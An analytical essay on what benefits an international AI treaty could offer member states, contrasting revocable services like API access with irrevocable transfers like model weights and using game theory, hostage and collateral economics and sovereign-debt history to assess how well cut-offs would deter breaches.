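# Revocable services and irrevocable transfers as benefits in an AI treaty

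## What an AI treaty could offer its members, and why withdrawal matters

Under an international agreement on artificial intelligence, states would accept limits on how they develop or use the technology. In return, several published proposals would give members use of advanced models, computing power, training for engineers, money, or a place in joint research. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, call efforts to spread AI's gains across borders "benefit sharing". Some benefits can also help enforce the agreement, because the provider (the state, company or joint body that supplies the benefit) can stop supplying them if the recipient (the member state that gets the benefit) breaks the rules. How well that threat deters violations depends on what the recipient would lose.

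Suppose two states join an AI treaty and each gets the use of the same AI model. The first receives a copy of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and loads them onto its own computers. The second receives API (application programming interface) access. Its software sends requests over a network to the provider's computers, which run the model and send back the answers, while the weights stay on those computers. A year later, inspectors discover that both states have secretly trained a model that the treaty forbids, and the provider announces that both have lost their benefit. Government offices and companies in the second state that relied on the model stop getting answers. The first state still has a usable copy of the weights, so it can keep running the model if it has enough computing power, and at most it misses the next version.

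The weights in this example are an irrevocable transfer, a benefit the recipient still holds after the provider stops cooperating. API access is a revocable service, a benefit that comes continuously from outside the recipient's control and that the provider can end. We call ending it, temporarily or permanently, a cut-off.

Metered compute is also a revocable service. The customer rents computing power on machines the provider controls, with usage measured. An API customer can only query someone else's model, whereas a metered compute customer can run its own software, including models it has built. Dennis and colleagues point out that a cloud computing supplier can grant, adjust or withdraw access as needed. Donated chips can provide the same computing power, but once they are in the recipient's own data centre, the provider can't turn them off unless the chips have a built-in way to do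 so.

### The exchange behind the proposals

The limits mostly concern the training of very large models. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals published since 2023 and found that most of them regulate any model whose training uses more than a set amount of computation, counted in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, or FLOP). The thresholds they list differ by a factor of ten thousand, from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. A developer training a model above the threshold would typically have to pass safety evaluations and meet security requirements. Some proposals add a second, higher threshold, above which only a joint international laboratory could train models, and a few add a third, above which nobody could.

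A state with no large AI industry gives up little today by accepting this, but it does give up an option for the future. Dennis and colleagues expect some states to stay out, or look for ways around the rules, because they fear for the domestic industry they hope to have. Benefits are meant to make joining and complying more attractive. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) describes them as compensation for the costs of regulation and of not spreading dangerous technology. Its title recalls Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which set out a similar bargain for nuclear energy.

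Dennis and colleagues divide what a provider could share into three kinds, following the stages of production: the resources that go into developing AI, access to the finished systems, and the financial proceeds. The division is useful for asking who gains what. It is less useful for asking what a provider could take back, because each kind includes things a recipient keeps and things it does not. Their examples sort roughly like this:

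| Kind of benefit | Stays with the recipient | Ends when the provider stops |
|---|---|---|
| Development resources | Donated chips, engineers' training, datasets, details of training methods | Cloud computing time, hours on a shared pool of computers |
| Access to AI systems | Downloadable weights | Use through an application or an API |
| Financial proceeds | Cash already paid | Payments still to come, such as dividends from an international fund |

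A revocable service also has to be worth more than what the recipient could get without the treaty. Dennis and colleagues report that in January 2025, people in most countries could already use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and could download free models not far behind the best. A treaty that promised ordinary commercial access would therefore offer most states something they could already buy.

A subsidy would have some value to members. The same report puts a month of moderate API use at about $18 in early 2025, roughly 9% of monthly GDP per head in India and 17% in Ethiopia. But losing the subsidy would be a mild penalty if the recipient could still buy access at the list price. For the threat of a cut-off to be effective, either the treaty has to offer something the market does not (a model its developer has not released, or scarce computing time), or the commercial suppliers have to join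 the cut-off.

### Attracting members and penalising breach

A benefit can persuade a state to join an agreement, and it can deter a member from breaching the agreement's limits. Advocates of benefit sharing tend to treat these as the same effect, but a gift that can't be taken back can be a strong reason to join and still do nothing to deter a breach.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a state loses 6 units of value a year for ten years by accepting the treaty's limits, or 60 in all. One provider offers weights and training worth 100, delivered on the first day. Another offers API access and computing time worth 10 a year for ten years, also 100 in total. If the state values a unit next year as much as a unit today, it gains 40 by joining under either offer, so both give it the same incentive to join.

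After a year, the state reconsiders. Nine more years of limits would cost it 54. If it took the gift, it can drop the limits, save the 54 and keep everything it received. If it took the service, dropping the limits would save it 54 but forfeit service worth 90, leaving it 36 worse off.

The example favors the service by assuming that somebody detects the breach, that the provider actually cuts off access, and that the state gains nothing from the breach except the cost it saves. A government might also expect a large military or economic gain from the forbidden model. And if a free model worth 5 a year to this state came out after it had joined, the state would lose only 5 a year from a cut-off, less than the 6 it would save by breaching, so the service would no longer deter it.

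Gifts can still be useful, because a state that already enjoys the gains from AI has less reason to race for them. Dennis and colleagues give this as one motive for sharing, since it makes "losing" the race less harmful. They also report a worry from formal models of AI competition that sharing certain technologies narrows the gap between leader and follower, and a follower with a better chance of winning may enter a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. So a gift might reduce a state's wish to cheat or increase its ability to, and which effect is stronger probably depends on the gift. Frontier model weights would add far more to that ability than cash for hospitals would. Neither gift gives the provider anything to withhold afterwards.

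The two jobs also conflict. Many states want benefits that make them less dependent on foreign suppliers, such as skills, data centres and models of their own, but they would keep most of these if they withdrew. A cut-off hurts recipients because they depend on the benefit, and that dependence also makes them fear coercion. O'Keefe writes that benefit sharing must be "simultaneously empowering to recipient states and robust to their defection," but a benefit that meets both requirements is hard to design.

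### What the proposals would hand over, and how they would take it back

O'Keefe proposes that the United States and its allies lead a group of states that regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits, and keep dangerous capabilities from spreading to non-members. He lists five possible benefits: subsidised access to models already in use, help in adapting models to local needs, dedicated inference capacity (computing power set aside for running models), domestic capacity-building, and cash. He warns that a recipient could defect and "still walk away with shared assets", such as compute and weights. States that do not comply would risk expulsion, and with it the loss of frontier hardware and software. He does not specify how a provider would withdraw each benefit, leaving that to future "technical and political tools".

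His scheme makes the problem harder by letting recipients choose from the list according to their needs. A government that is thinking of breaking the agreement will prefer cash and training to API access, because the provider can't take those back. An honest government that worries about depending on a foreign supplier will prefer them too, so the provider learns little from the choice. It may also end up with nothing to withdraw from the members it has most reason to doubt.

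The strictest proposals rely less on benefits. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, with room for supervised exceptions, to prevent artificial superintelligence. Its preamble mentions preserving access to the benefits of AI, and its third article lets members contribute to one another's capacity-building, including for beneficial uses of safe AI. These contributions are voluntary, and a member that withdraws would keep the skills they paid for. The first article offers a stronger inducement, since it allows only parties to carry out supervised AI activities and to own chips that could be dangerous without supervision.

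The MIRI Technical Governance Team, a group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a similar agreement that is more specific about benefits. Members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial applications, and poorer members would get technical assistance and help with costs. Cluster access is a revocable service when the machines a state uses are in another country, but the team does not describe a procedure for ending access after a breach.

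That penalty would in any case not affect the states that matter most, those with large clusters on their own soil. The team has a different rule for them, which requires a state that leaves the agreement to spend twelve months helping to neutralise its clusters. This depends on cooperation from a government that has just decided to stop cooperating. The rule is backed by sanctions, then cyber operations, then the seizure or disabling of hardware. These measures seem to be the real deterrent in this design, with the benefits serving mainly to recruit members.

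Of these papers, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) explains most plainly how a benefit would end. An international agency would set safeguards for frontier AI and monitor whether states follow them. Only states that comply could import the most advanced AI chips, much as states without international safeguards face restrictions on importing nuclear material under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. If an excluded state came back into compliance, exporters could reassess the exclusion.

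Chips already delivered are an irrevocable transfer, and they keep working after the shipments stop. Belfield answers that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because new generations make the old ones outdated within years or even months. A state that wants to stay at the frontier therefore needs a continuing supply, and exporters can withhold the next delivery even though they cannot recover the last one. This argument is good for a state that wants a competitive AI industry ten years from now. It is much weaker for a state that already has enough chips to finish a single forbidden training run, because a penalty that builds up over several years does not deter a government that expects to finish within one. The MIRI Technical Governance Team worries about this second kind of state, which thinks it can reach superintelligence before anyone stops it and decides to try.

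Belfield also proposes a joint project in which the United States, its allies and leading companies would train frontier models together. He compares it with the F-35 fighter programme, which had three tiers of partners. The tiers differed in how much technology partners received and how early they got the aircraft, and a partner can lose its place in such a queue.

The project would have to decide how members get the finished model, which is the same question as in the opening example. It could run the model centrally and give each member API access, which it could end for one member without affecting the others. Or it could give the weights to a licensed body in each country. Members would probably prefer the second arrangement, since their data would stay at home and nobody abroad could cut off their access. The project could still revoke the licence after a breach, but the copy would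 keep running unless the member's own authorities, who may have ordered the breach, shut it down.

A bargain between two governments could be simpler. A leading state could let an ally use a model that is not on public sale, monitor that use, and ask the ally in exchange to tighten its domestic controls on dangerous AI. This access meets both conditions, since the ally cannot buy it elsewhere and the provider can end it quickly. But the provider could also end it for an unrelated reason, and that risk makes the offer less valuable to the ally.

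Governments' commitments fell far short of this when Dennis and colleagues surveyed them in early 2025. They judged that none of the initiatives they cited was large or inclusive enough to count as a comprehensive global scheme. The United States had launched a partnership with a $100 million pledge for capacity-building and wider access to AI in developing countries. China's Global AI Governance Initiative promised poorer countries help with infrastructure and access to AI products and services. Their report mentions no limit on AI development that recipients of either would have to accept, and without one, benefits cannot be withdrawn as a penalty for exceeding it.

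## How hostages and collateral make a promise credible

A government that joins an AI treaty makes a promise that no court can enforce, and other members may have to act on it before they know whether the government will keep it. Economists have studied such promises for decades, mostly in trade and lending. One remedy they examine is a pledge, which is something the party making the promise puts at risk and loses if it breaks its word.

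### How a pledge changes the choice

The simplest model of the problem is the trust game. The trustor moves first and decides whether to rely on the trustee. If she does, he decides whether to honour or abuse her trust. In an invented example, both get 0 if the trustor stays out, and each gets 5 if she trusts him and he honours that trust. If he abuses it, he gets 9 and she loses 4.

The trustee gets 9 if he abuses the trustor's trust and 5 if he honors it, so he would abuse it. The trustor can foresee this and stays out, so both get 0 when each could have had 5. A verbal promise doesn't help, because once she has trusted him he still does better by breaking it.

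Now suppose the trustee pledges something worth 6 to him before she decides. He loses it only if she trusts him and he abuses that trust.

| What happens | Trustor's payoff | Trustee's payoff without a pledge | Trustee's payoff with a pledge worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| She stays out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| She trusts, he honours | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| She trusts, he abuses | −4 | 9 | 3 |

With the pledge in place, he gets 5 from honouring her trust and 3 from abusing it, so she can safely trust him. He also has a reason to offer the pledge voluntarily, since it raises his payoff from 0 to 5. *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009) gives the general rule that the pledge must be worth more to the trustee than his gain from abusing trust instead of honouring it, which here is 9 − 5 = 4. In this version the trustor never receives the pledge, so the result would hold even if it were worthless to her.

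Pledges are harder to design when an honest trustee can lose one by accident. Suppose bad luck sometimes looks like abuse, so that a trustee who behaves well still has a one-in-five chance of losing his pledge. Honouring trust now gives him 5 minus a fifth of the pledge, and abusing it leaves him with 9 minus the whole pledge. The pledge must be worth at least 5 to keep him honest, but if it is worth more than 25, the expected accidental loss is larger than the 5 he hoped to earn, and he won't post it. Raub's fuller model also has such an upper limit, but only when accidents are possible. An AI treaty that threatened enormous losses on unreliable evidence would likewise give states that meant to comply good reason not to join.

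A pledge can also reveal what kind of trustee is offering it. Raub's running example is an employee who buys a house near a new job. Buying is less of a burden for someone who expects to stay than for someone waiting for a better offer in another city, so the employer can infer something about the employee's plans. In Raub's model, this works only if posting the pledge burdens the reliable type less than the unreliable type. O'Keefe's menu of benefits may not meet this condition, since depending on a foreign service can burden an honest government as much as a dishonest one.

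*Hostages as a Commitment Device* (Raub and Keren, 1993) combined a game-theoretic model with an empirical test, and Raub's later survey groups its results with other experiments on trust games and prisoner's dilemmas. In these experiments, people cooperated markedly more when the injured party would receive some compensation from the pledge. In the simple model, compensation should not matter, because a large enough pledge prevents the abuse altogether. Perhaps people doubt that the pledge will work, or want compensation if it doesn't. A government deciding whether to rely on a rival's promise may well feel the same, though laboratory subjects playing for small stakes are weak evidence about governments.

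### The temptation to keep what one holds

Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960), recalls that ancient enemies exchanged hostages and drank wine from the same glass to show that nobody had poisoned it. In his starkest example, a kidnapper has lost his nerve and wants to free his prisoner, but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner would gladly promise silence but can't make the promise believable. Schelling suggests that the prisoner confess to something that would expose him to blackmail or, if he has nothing to confess, commit such an act in front of the kidnapper. The kidnapper can then believe the promise and free him, because he has the power to hurt the prisoner if he breaks it.

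A hostage in the strict sense is valuable to the giver but of little use to the holder, like the sons of two rulers who each send one to live at the other's court. The holder can punish a broken promise but has little reason to want the promise broken.

Ordinary business contracts sometimes contain the same device, as Williamson argued in *Credible Commitments* (1983) and *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). In his model, a supplier can make a product with either general machinery or specialised equipment. General machinery is expensive to run but can serve any customer. Specialised equipment is cheaper overall, but the supplier has to pay for it in advance, and it loses its value if the buyer cancels.

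Suppose a supplier can make a unit for 120 with general machinery, or for 100 with specialised equipment, of which 60 is spent in advance and 40 on production. If the buyer can cancel for free, it will do so whenever the product turns out to be worth less than the price of 100, and the supplier will lose the 60. The supplier will foresee this and either use the general machinery or charge more. If the buyer pledges 60, which the supplier receives on cancellation, the supplier breaks even whether or not the buyer cancels, and can offer the price of 100.

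The pledge also leads the buyer to cancel efficiently, which means cancelling exactly when the product is worth less than the 40 it would still cost to produce. If the product turns out to be worth 70, the buyer loses 30 by taking delivery and 60 by cancelling, so the buyer takes it. If it is worth only 30, the buyer loses 70 by taking delivery and 60 by cancelling, so the buyer cancels.

A pledge of money compensates the supplier exactly for a cancellation, but it also gives the supplier a reason to cause one. The supplier might withhold information the buyer needs, or observe the letter of the contract while performing badly. Williamson adds that the buyer may be unable to check how much the supplier invested. A supplier could claim to have spent 60 on equipment, spend 30, and then find a technicality that lets it keep the full pledge. He calls this danger the "expropriation hazard" and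 illustrates it with a king who loves two daughters equally and has to send one as a hostage. Williamson writes that the king should send the "ugly" one because her host will be less tempted to keep her.

A party can make its promise credible without handing anything over by investing in something that is useful only while the relationship lasts. In an example Williamson takes from the economist Benjamin Klein, a company that licenses restaurants or shops rents each operator the land under the outlet on a short lease. An operator who cuts corners on quality can lose the lease, and with it the money he put into the building. Williamson points out that this threat would fail if the operator could sell the outlet to the highest bidder after termination, because he would then get his money back.

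Kronman's *Contract Law and the State of Nature* (1985) distinguishes hostages from three other ways to secure a promise where there is no court: collateral, hand-tying and union. Collateral is valuable to both parties and passes to the holder after a breach, so it compensates the victim but also carries Williamson's hazard. In hand-tying, a party makes a breach impossible or very damaging for itself without giving the other side anything. Union removes the conflict by joining the parties' interests, as a marriage between ruling families or a merger of two firms can do. Common ownership, which resembles union, is the last resort on Williamson's list of remedies when contracts and pledges prove too risky.

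### Who holds what in an AI treaty

A prepaid deposit is a hostage in the strict sense, because the recipient has already handed over its own money when it decides whether to breach. Next year's API access is not, because the recipient has handed nothing over. The provider still owns the computers and the model, and is only threatening to stop providing access.

| Arrangement | Who holds it | What happens to it after a breach |
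|---|---|---|
| API access or metered compute for future years | The provider; the recipient has pledged nothing | The provider stops the service and can use the computers for something else |
| Deposit that works as collateral | The provider holds the recipient's money | The provider keeps the money |
| Deposit that works as a hostage | The provider or a neutral bank holds the recipient's money | The money goes to a third party, so the provider gains nothing |
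| Software and procedures built around the provider's model | The recipient | They lose much of their value, and the provider gains nothing |

The threat to stop a future service relies on what Raub calls repeated encounters, in which each side cooperates today because the other could refuse to cooperate tomorrow. He treats pledges as an addition to this mechanism, useful when people will meet only once or when one of them has a "golden opportunity" to cheat that outweighs any future dealings. A government that expects a single forbidden training run to give it superintelligence has such an opportunity. A deposit could add to the penalty for cheating, but it would have to be very large to deter that government, and few states would leave so much money in a rival's hands.

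A provider that may keep a $1 billion deposit gains $1 billion by establishing a breach. It may also supply much of the evidence, since the states most able to provide frontier AI tend to have the strongest intelligence services. It could accuse a compliant recipient or treat an ambiguous record as a violation. Promising a future service creates a similar but weaker incentive, because a provider short of computing power could sell the withdrawn hours to another customer. Sending forfeited deposits to a third party removes much of the motive to claim a breach, but also removes the compensation that made people in the experiments more willing to cooperate. Some designs balance the risk by having the provider pledge something to the recipient in return.

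Software built around one provider's model comes closest to Klein's short lease. Suppose a tax authority spends three years adapting its systems to a particular model and training staff to check that model's answers. If the provider ends access, the authority has to redo much of this work with another model. The provider can't steal the investment, so it has little to gain from a false accusation. But it can exploit the authority's dependence by raising the price or attaching political demands. Raub sees the same weakness in the employee's house. Nobody will confiscate the house, but owning it makes it harder for the employee to leave if the employer breaks its own promises.

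Kronman's other two categories, hand-tying and union, also have counterparts in an AI treaty. A state would tie its own hands if it dismantled the data centres it would need for a forbidden training run. Belfield's joint frontier project is a partial union. Members would own a share in the same work, but a government could still expect to gain more from a secret model of its own.

### The compliance condition

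The trust game's rule applies to a pledge that the trustee loses all at once and for certain. Cutting off a service spreads the loss over years, and it happens only if somebody detects the breach. The recipient also loses only part of the service's value, because it can fall back on what it kept, an open model, or another supplier.

Let G be what the recipient gains from a breach, including what it saves by dropping the treaty's limits. Let p be the probability that the breach leads to a cut-off. In year t, the service is worth Vₜ to the recipient and the fallback is worth Fₜ. A discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, converts next year's value into today's. If δ = 0.9, a benefit worth 1 next year is worth 0.9 now.

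A recipient that complies gets the discounted sum of Vₜ. A recipient that breaches gets G, and then in each later year it has the service with probability 1 − p and the fallback with probability p. Subtracting one total from the other leaves the compliance condition:

G ≤ p × the sum over all years of the cut-off of δᵗ × (Vₜ − Fₜ)

The left side is the gain from a breach and the right side is the expected loss. The service counts toward that loss only to the extent that it is better than the fallback.

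Suppose G = 4, p = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, and losses start one year after the breach. If the cut-off is permanent, the discount factors 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on add up to 9. The right side is 0.5 × 9, or 4.5, times the yearly advantage of the service over the fallback, so that advantage has to be at least 4 ÷ 4.5, or about 0.89. If the cut-off lasts three years, the factors add up to 2.439, and the yearly advantage has to be at least about 3.28.

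| Length of the cut-off | Sum of the discount factors | Yearly advantage over the fallback needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 9.00 | 0.89 |
| Ten years | 5.86 | 1.36 |
| Three years | 2.44 | 3.28 |
| One year | 0.90 | 8.89 |

So to be deterred, a recipient that expects its suspension to end after three years must value access nearly four times as much as one that expects to lose it for good. Deterrence depends on how long the recipient expects the suspension to last, even if the treaty specifies a different length. If earlier violators regained access within three years, a formally permanent cut-off will deter about as well as a three-year one.

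The probability p is the chance that inspectors find the breach multiplied by the chance that the provider then withdraws the service. Withdrawal may not be worthwhile for the provider if the recipient is a good customer or a military ally. With a 50% chance of detection and a 60% chance that the provider follows through, p falls to 0.3, and the advantage needed under a permanent cut-off rises from 0.89 to 1.48.

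A recipient's patience matters about as much. A government that expects to lose office soon, or thinks AI will transform the world within a few years, may care little about distant services. With δ = 0.7, the factors add up to only 2.33 even for a permanent cut-off, so the advantage needed is 3.43. Permanent exclusion therefore deters such a government slightly less than a three-year exclusion deters the patient one.

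False accusations weaken deterrence and also discourage states from joining. If a compliant recipient has a 10% chance of being wrongly and permanently cut off, breaching raises the risk only from 10% to 50%. The difference, 0.4, replaces p, and the advantage needed rises to 1.11. A provider that cut off honest and dishonest recipients equally often would deter nobody, however valuable its service.

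### Lending to governments as a test

Loans to foreign governments are the hardest test of this reasoning, because lenders can often seize little if the borrower stops paying. Governments still repay most of the time, and economists have long disagreed about why.

One answer is that a government in default loses access to credit. This argument is associated with Eaton and Gersovitz (1981). In *Poor-Country Borrowing in Private Financial Markets and the Repudiation Issue*, they explain that a country may borrow repeatedly to keep consumption steady when its income falls, to pay for investments that earn more than the interest, or to adjust gradually after a shock such as the oil price rises of 1973 and 1979. A country that expects to need credit again has something to lose by defaulting. In their analysis, lenders will lend only as much as the threatened sanctions can protect, a limit they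 call the credit ceiling. AI benefits have a similar ceiling. With the figures above, a service that beats the fallback by 0.5 a year can deter breaches worth up to 2.25, and a treaty that requires more restraint needs some other form of enforcement.

The historical record gives this argument only mixed support. Eaton and Gersovitz report that North Korea could not borrow after a default in the 1970s that it had not settled to its lenders' satisfaction. At the end of 1935, Latin American borrowers were behind on interest for 77% of the dollar loans that Americans held, and private lenders then did little business with the governments of poor countries until the 1970s. This long gap in lending is poor evidence that lenders singled out defaulters for punishment, because Argentina, with only 24% of its loans in default, belonged to the same region and the same thin market.

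Grossman and Van Huyck, in *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim*, read the history differently. They note that defaults usually come in hard times, cover part of the debt, and don't stop the country from borrowing again soon afterwards. They explain this by arguing that lenders distinguish a default they can excuse from an outright refusal to pay. Even so, a government that has watched others return to the market quickly may expect its own exclusion to be short, and the compliance condition shows how much that expectation can weaken deterrence.

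#### Why losing credit may not hurt

Bulow and Rogoff (1989), in *Sovereign Debt*, showed that even permanent exclusion from borrowing cannot by itself support lending to a small country under fairly general conditions. The crucial assumption is that a country in default can still save and buy insurance abroad.

Cole and Kehoe (1997) give a simple version of the proof in the Minneapolis Fed's *Quarterly Review*. In an example with invented numbers, a government can invest 100 every second year in a project that returns 150 a year later. It starts with no money of its own, and the interest rate is 10%. It borrows 100, receives 150, repays 110 and keeps 40. A year later it borrows again, and the cycle repeats forever.

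Suppose the borrower refuses to repay after one harvest. It has 150, deposits 91 with a foreign bank and spends 59. A year later the deposit has grown to 100, enough to pay for the next project without a loan. By repeating this after each harvest, the borrower can spend 59 every second year instead of 40. If the lenders never lend to it again, it loses nothing, because it no longer needs loans.

The general proof starts from the moment when the present value of the country's debt is highest. After that, the country will on balance be paying its lenders back. It can default then, deposit the payments it would have made, and use the deposits to finance everything it had planned to do, with money left over. Lenders who foresee this won't let the debt reach that point. The same reasoning applies to any smaller peak, so they lend nothing.

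In *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt*, also from 1989, Bulow and Rogoff argue that uncertain harvests don't make the threat of losing credit effective, because a country can buy insurance. It would need insurance because a bank deposit alone protects it from a bad year less well than flexible credit does. The country would pay cash in advance, so an insurer would have no reason to care about its record as a borrower. The banks it owes might refuse to deal with it, but they would have to persuade every other financial institution to refuse as well.

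#### The recipient with another supplier

In AI, the counterpart of the insurer who takes anyone's cash is a supplier outside the treaty that will sell to a government regardless of its conduct. In the earlier ten-year example, an equally good service from such a supplier at 5 a year would undo the threat just as the free model did, because the recipient would have a fallback worth 10 − 5 = 5.

Stockpiling corresponds to the bank deposit. The recipient can't save this year's computing hours for next year, but it can keep what it makes with them. It could use API access to distil its own model, training it on the provider's outputs, or buy chips with the money it saves under the treaty. A government planning a breach would stockpile first, so its fallback may be much better when it is cut off than when it signed.

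A small improvement in the recipient's fallback can make a breach worthwhile. Suppose access is worth 3 a year and the fallback 2, with the same G, p and δ as before and a permanent cut-off. The expected loss is 4.5 against a gain of 4, so the recipient complies. If a year of quiet preparation raises the fallback to 2.3, the expected loss drops to 3.15. The gain from a breach now exceeds the expected loss by 0.85, so the recipient does better by breaching unless the preparation uses up that difference. A provider that measures the fallback only when the treaty begins would miss this change.

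Lending differs from supplying AI models in ways that mostly favour the treaty. A dollar is worth the same from any bank, whereas an outside supplier's model may be clearly worse than the provider's. Belfield's point about chips also applies to models. A recipient that wants each new generation stays dependent on its provider, unlike a government with ample savings. This advantage lasts only while the provider keeps improving its models and outside suppliers stay behind. The sovereign-debt result therefore does not prove that AI cut-offs must fail, but it is a good reason to begin an assessment with the alternatives a recipient would have, including suppliers outside the treaty.

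#### What could still support repayment

Replies to Bulow and Rogoff mostly question the assumption that a defaulter can do as well outside the credit market. Cole and Kehoe mention work by Wolfgang Pesendorfer in which a country that can hold assets but not borrow sometimes has to bear risks that borrowing would have let it shed. Fear of those risks can be enough to make it repay. In an AI treaty, the threat to withdraw a service likewise keeps some deterrent effect if the substitute for that service is imperfect.

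In their own reply, Cole and Kehoe accept the assumption and agree that losing credit alone cannot support lending, but they reject the further claim that lenders need direct sanctions. A government has other relationships that depend on trust, and a default could damage those too. In their model, the government also employs workers each year and pays them after they have done the work. If we add workers who cost 100 a year and produce 150 to the numerical example, a government that cheats both lenders and workers keeps 210 at once, 110 from the loan and 100 in wages. If no worker ever trusts it again, it loses 50 a year forever, which is worth 500 at an interest rate of 10%. It therefore repays the loan, although it would have no reason to if losing credit were the only penalty.

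Their inequality has the same form as the compliance condition, with an immediate gain on one side and a discounted stream of losses on the other. The losses have to continue. Adding a second group of lenders doesn't help, since it doubles what the government gains from default along with what it loses. A joint project whose benefits run out, such as building a single space station, doesn't help either, because near the end the government has too little left to lose. A treaty that offered one large AI project as its main benefit would have the same problem as the project neared completion, unless another followed.

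Cole and Kehoe suggest that this might explain why countries keep some treaties that have become costly. The United States might honour an expensive fishing agreement with Canada to protect Canada's trust in other matters, and perhaps Japan's trust in a defence pact. Such links could help an AI treaty, since a recipient that does not mind losing API access may still care about trade or military cooperation. But in the same model, it is equally consistent for the workers to ignore the default and keep working, and lending then collapses again. After a breach, members of an AI treaty would likewise have to choose whether to let it affect their other dealings with the violator, and those with profitable trade or a valued alliance at stake would have a reason not to.

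## What a recipient keeps after each kind of benefit is withdrawn

A recipient that is cut off loses only the difference between the service and its fallback, and part of that fallback often comes from the benefit itself. For example, a ministry that loses API access still has the software its staff wrote with the model's help, and one that received weights keeps them but won't get the next version. To estimate how much a recipient would lose, a provider therefore has to know more than whether a benefit is an irrevocable transfer or a revocable service. It also has to know what the recipient would keep and how quickly that would lose its value.

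Suppose an up-to-date model is worth 10 a year to a recipient. One state uses it through an API and has nothing to fall back on. Another has a copy of the weights, which is worth 10 in the first year after a cut-off, 6 in the second and 3.6 in the third, as newer models overtake it. With a discount factor of 0.9, as before, the API user loses 24.4 over a three-year cut-off and the owner of the copy loses 7.9. Because the copy ages, the provider can still impose about a third of the penalty it could impose on the API user. But the owner of the copy loses nothing in the first year, so the penalty comes too late to deter a government in a hurry.

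### Model weights

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) calls the public release of weights "one-directional". A developer that keeps a model closed can still release its weights later, but it can't undo a release. A treaty provider that delivers weights to a single government knows where the first copy went, but this hardly helps after a breach, because the government can make more copies and has no reason to hand them over. This might be different if the provider had encrypted the weights so that they ran only on approved chips.

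The provider also loses control over how the recipient uses the model. It can't monitor a copy that runs on someone else's computers, and the recipient can retrain the copy to remove its safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that removing safeguards this way can take minutes and a few dozen training examples. A licence that permits only civilian uses therefore depends on the recipient's willingness to comply.

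A cut-off stops new versions, corrections and technical help. It can also stop the recipient from using the model if it was running on rented machines. Tse and colleagues note that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run, so a state with weights but few chips depends on whoever supplies the chips. That dependence is weaker for small models, and Gomes describes compressed versions that run on consumer hardware.

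How fast a copy becomes outdated depends on what one measures. According to Stanford's *2025 AI Index Report*, cited by Gomes, the price of running a system about as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. That is a halving roughly every three months. Gomes also cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which range from a 9-fold to a 900-fold fall per year, depending on the task and the level of performance.

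These prices show how quickly a given ability stops being scarce. A two-year-old copy still translates and summarises as well as it did when new, but by then anyone can buy the same work cheaply. This limits the provider's gain from the copy's ageing, because the recipient can fall back on the old ability whether or not it kept the copy. The loss from a cut-off grows only if the newest models become more useful to this recipient than the old ones. A tax office that needs its letters sorted might be content with an old model for years, whereas a cyber-defence agency whose attackers use the latest models might find a year-old copy nearly worthless.

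### Training methods and trained people

A provider could also explain how it trains its models, including the code, network design and fine-tuning steps, and it couldn't later withdraw that explanation. But Dennis and colleagues point out that developers rarely share everything another team would need to repeat a training run, and that a team with good instructions may still lack the chips and data.

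The history of nuclear weapons suggests that instructions alone can be far from enough. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that weapons design depends on tacit knowledge, which exists in people rather than in words, equations or diagrams. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definition of the opposite, explicit knowledge, as knowledge that people can write down and therefore store and copy without meeting.

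*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article by MacKenzie and Spinardi from the same year, describes what happened when the Soviet Union got the explicit knowledge. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave the Soviets a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb that the United States would test in July. Soviet designers had excellent physicists and Stalin's full support, yet they took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Part of the delay came from producing plutonium in a country devastated by war, so the four years overstate the effect of missing know-how.

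Several British scientists had worked on the original atomic bomb, so Britain had experienced people as well as papers. Its project still took longer than the American one and produced a significantly different design. Training a recipient's engineers may therefore transfer less knowledge than the provider fears or the recipient hopes, particularly if each engineer saw only part of the work.

Tacit knowledge can also disappear. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if weapons design stopped and the designers trained no successors, a state that wanted the bomb again would have to repeat much of the original learning. The designers they interviewed at the two American weapons laboratories insisted that the laboratories' design programs, which had up to a million lines of code, did not replace human judgement. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number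 was falling as they retired.

Trained engineers retire far too slowly for the loss of their skills to punish a breach. Skills also fade only when people stop using them. A foreign provider can't make engineers stop, and a state that breaks an AI treaty to train a forbidden model gives them practice. Their knowledge of AI is more likely to go out of date than to be forgotten. The provider can speed this up by excluding them from new courses and its laboratories, but they can still read published research.

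Ritchie's *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a nuclear weapons complex, alongside its materials, institutions and skills. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that a state prepared to take shortcuts might build a crude nuclear device reasonably quickly. An AI treaty likewise can't count on a state forgetting how to build a forbidden system, especially if the state would be satisfied with a rough version.

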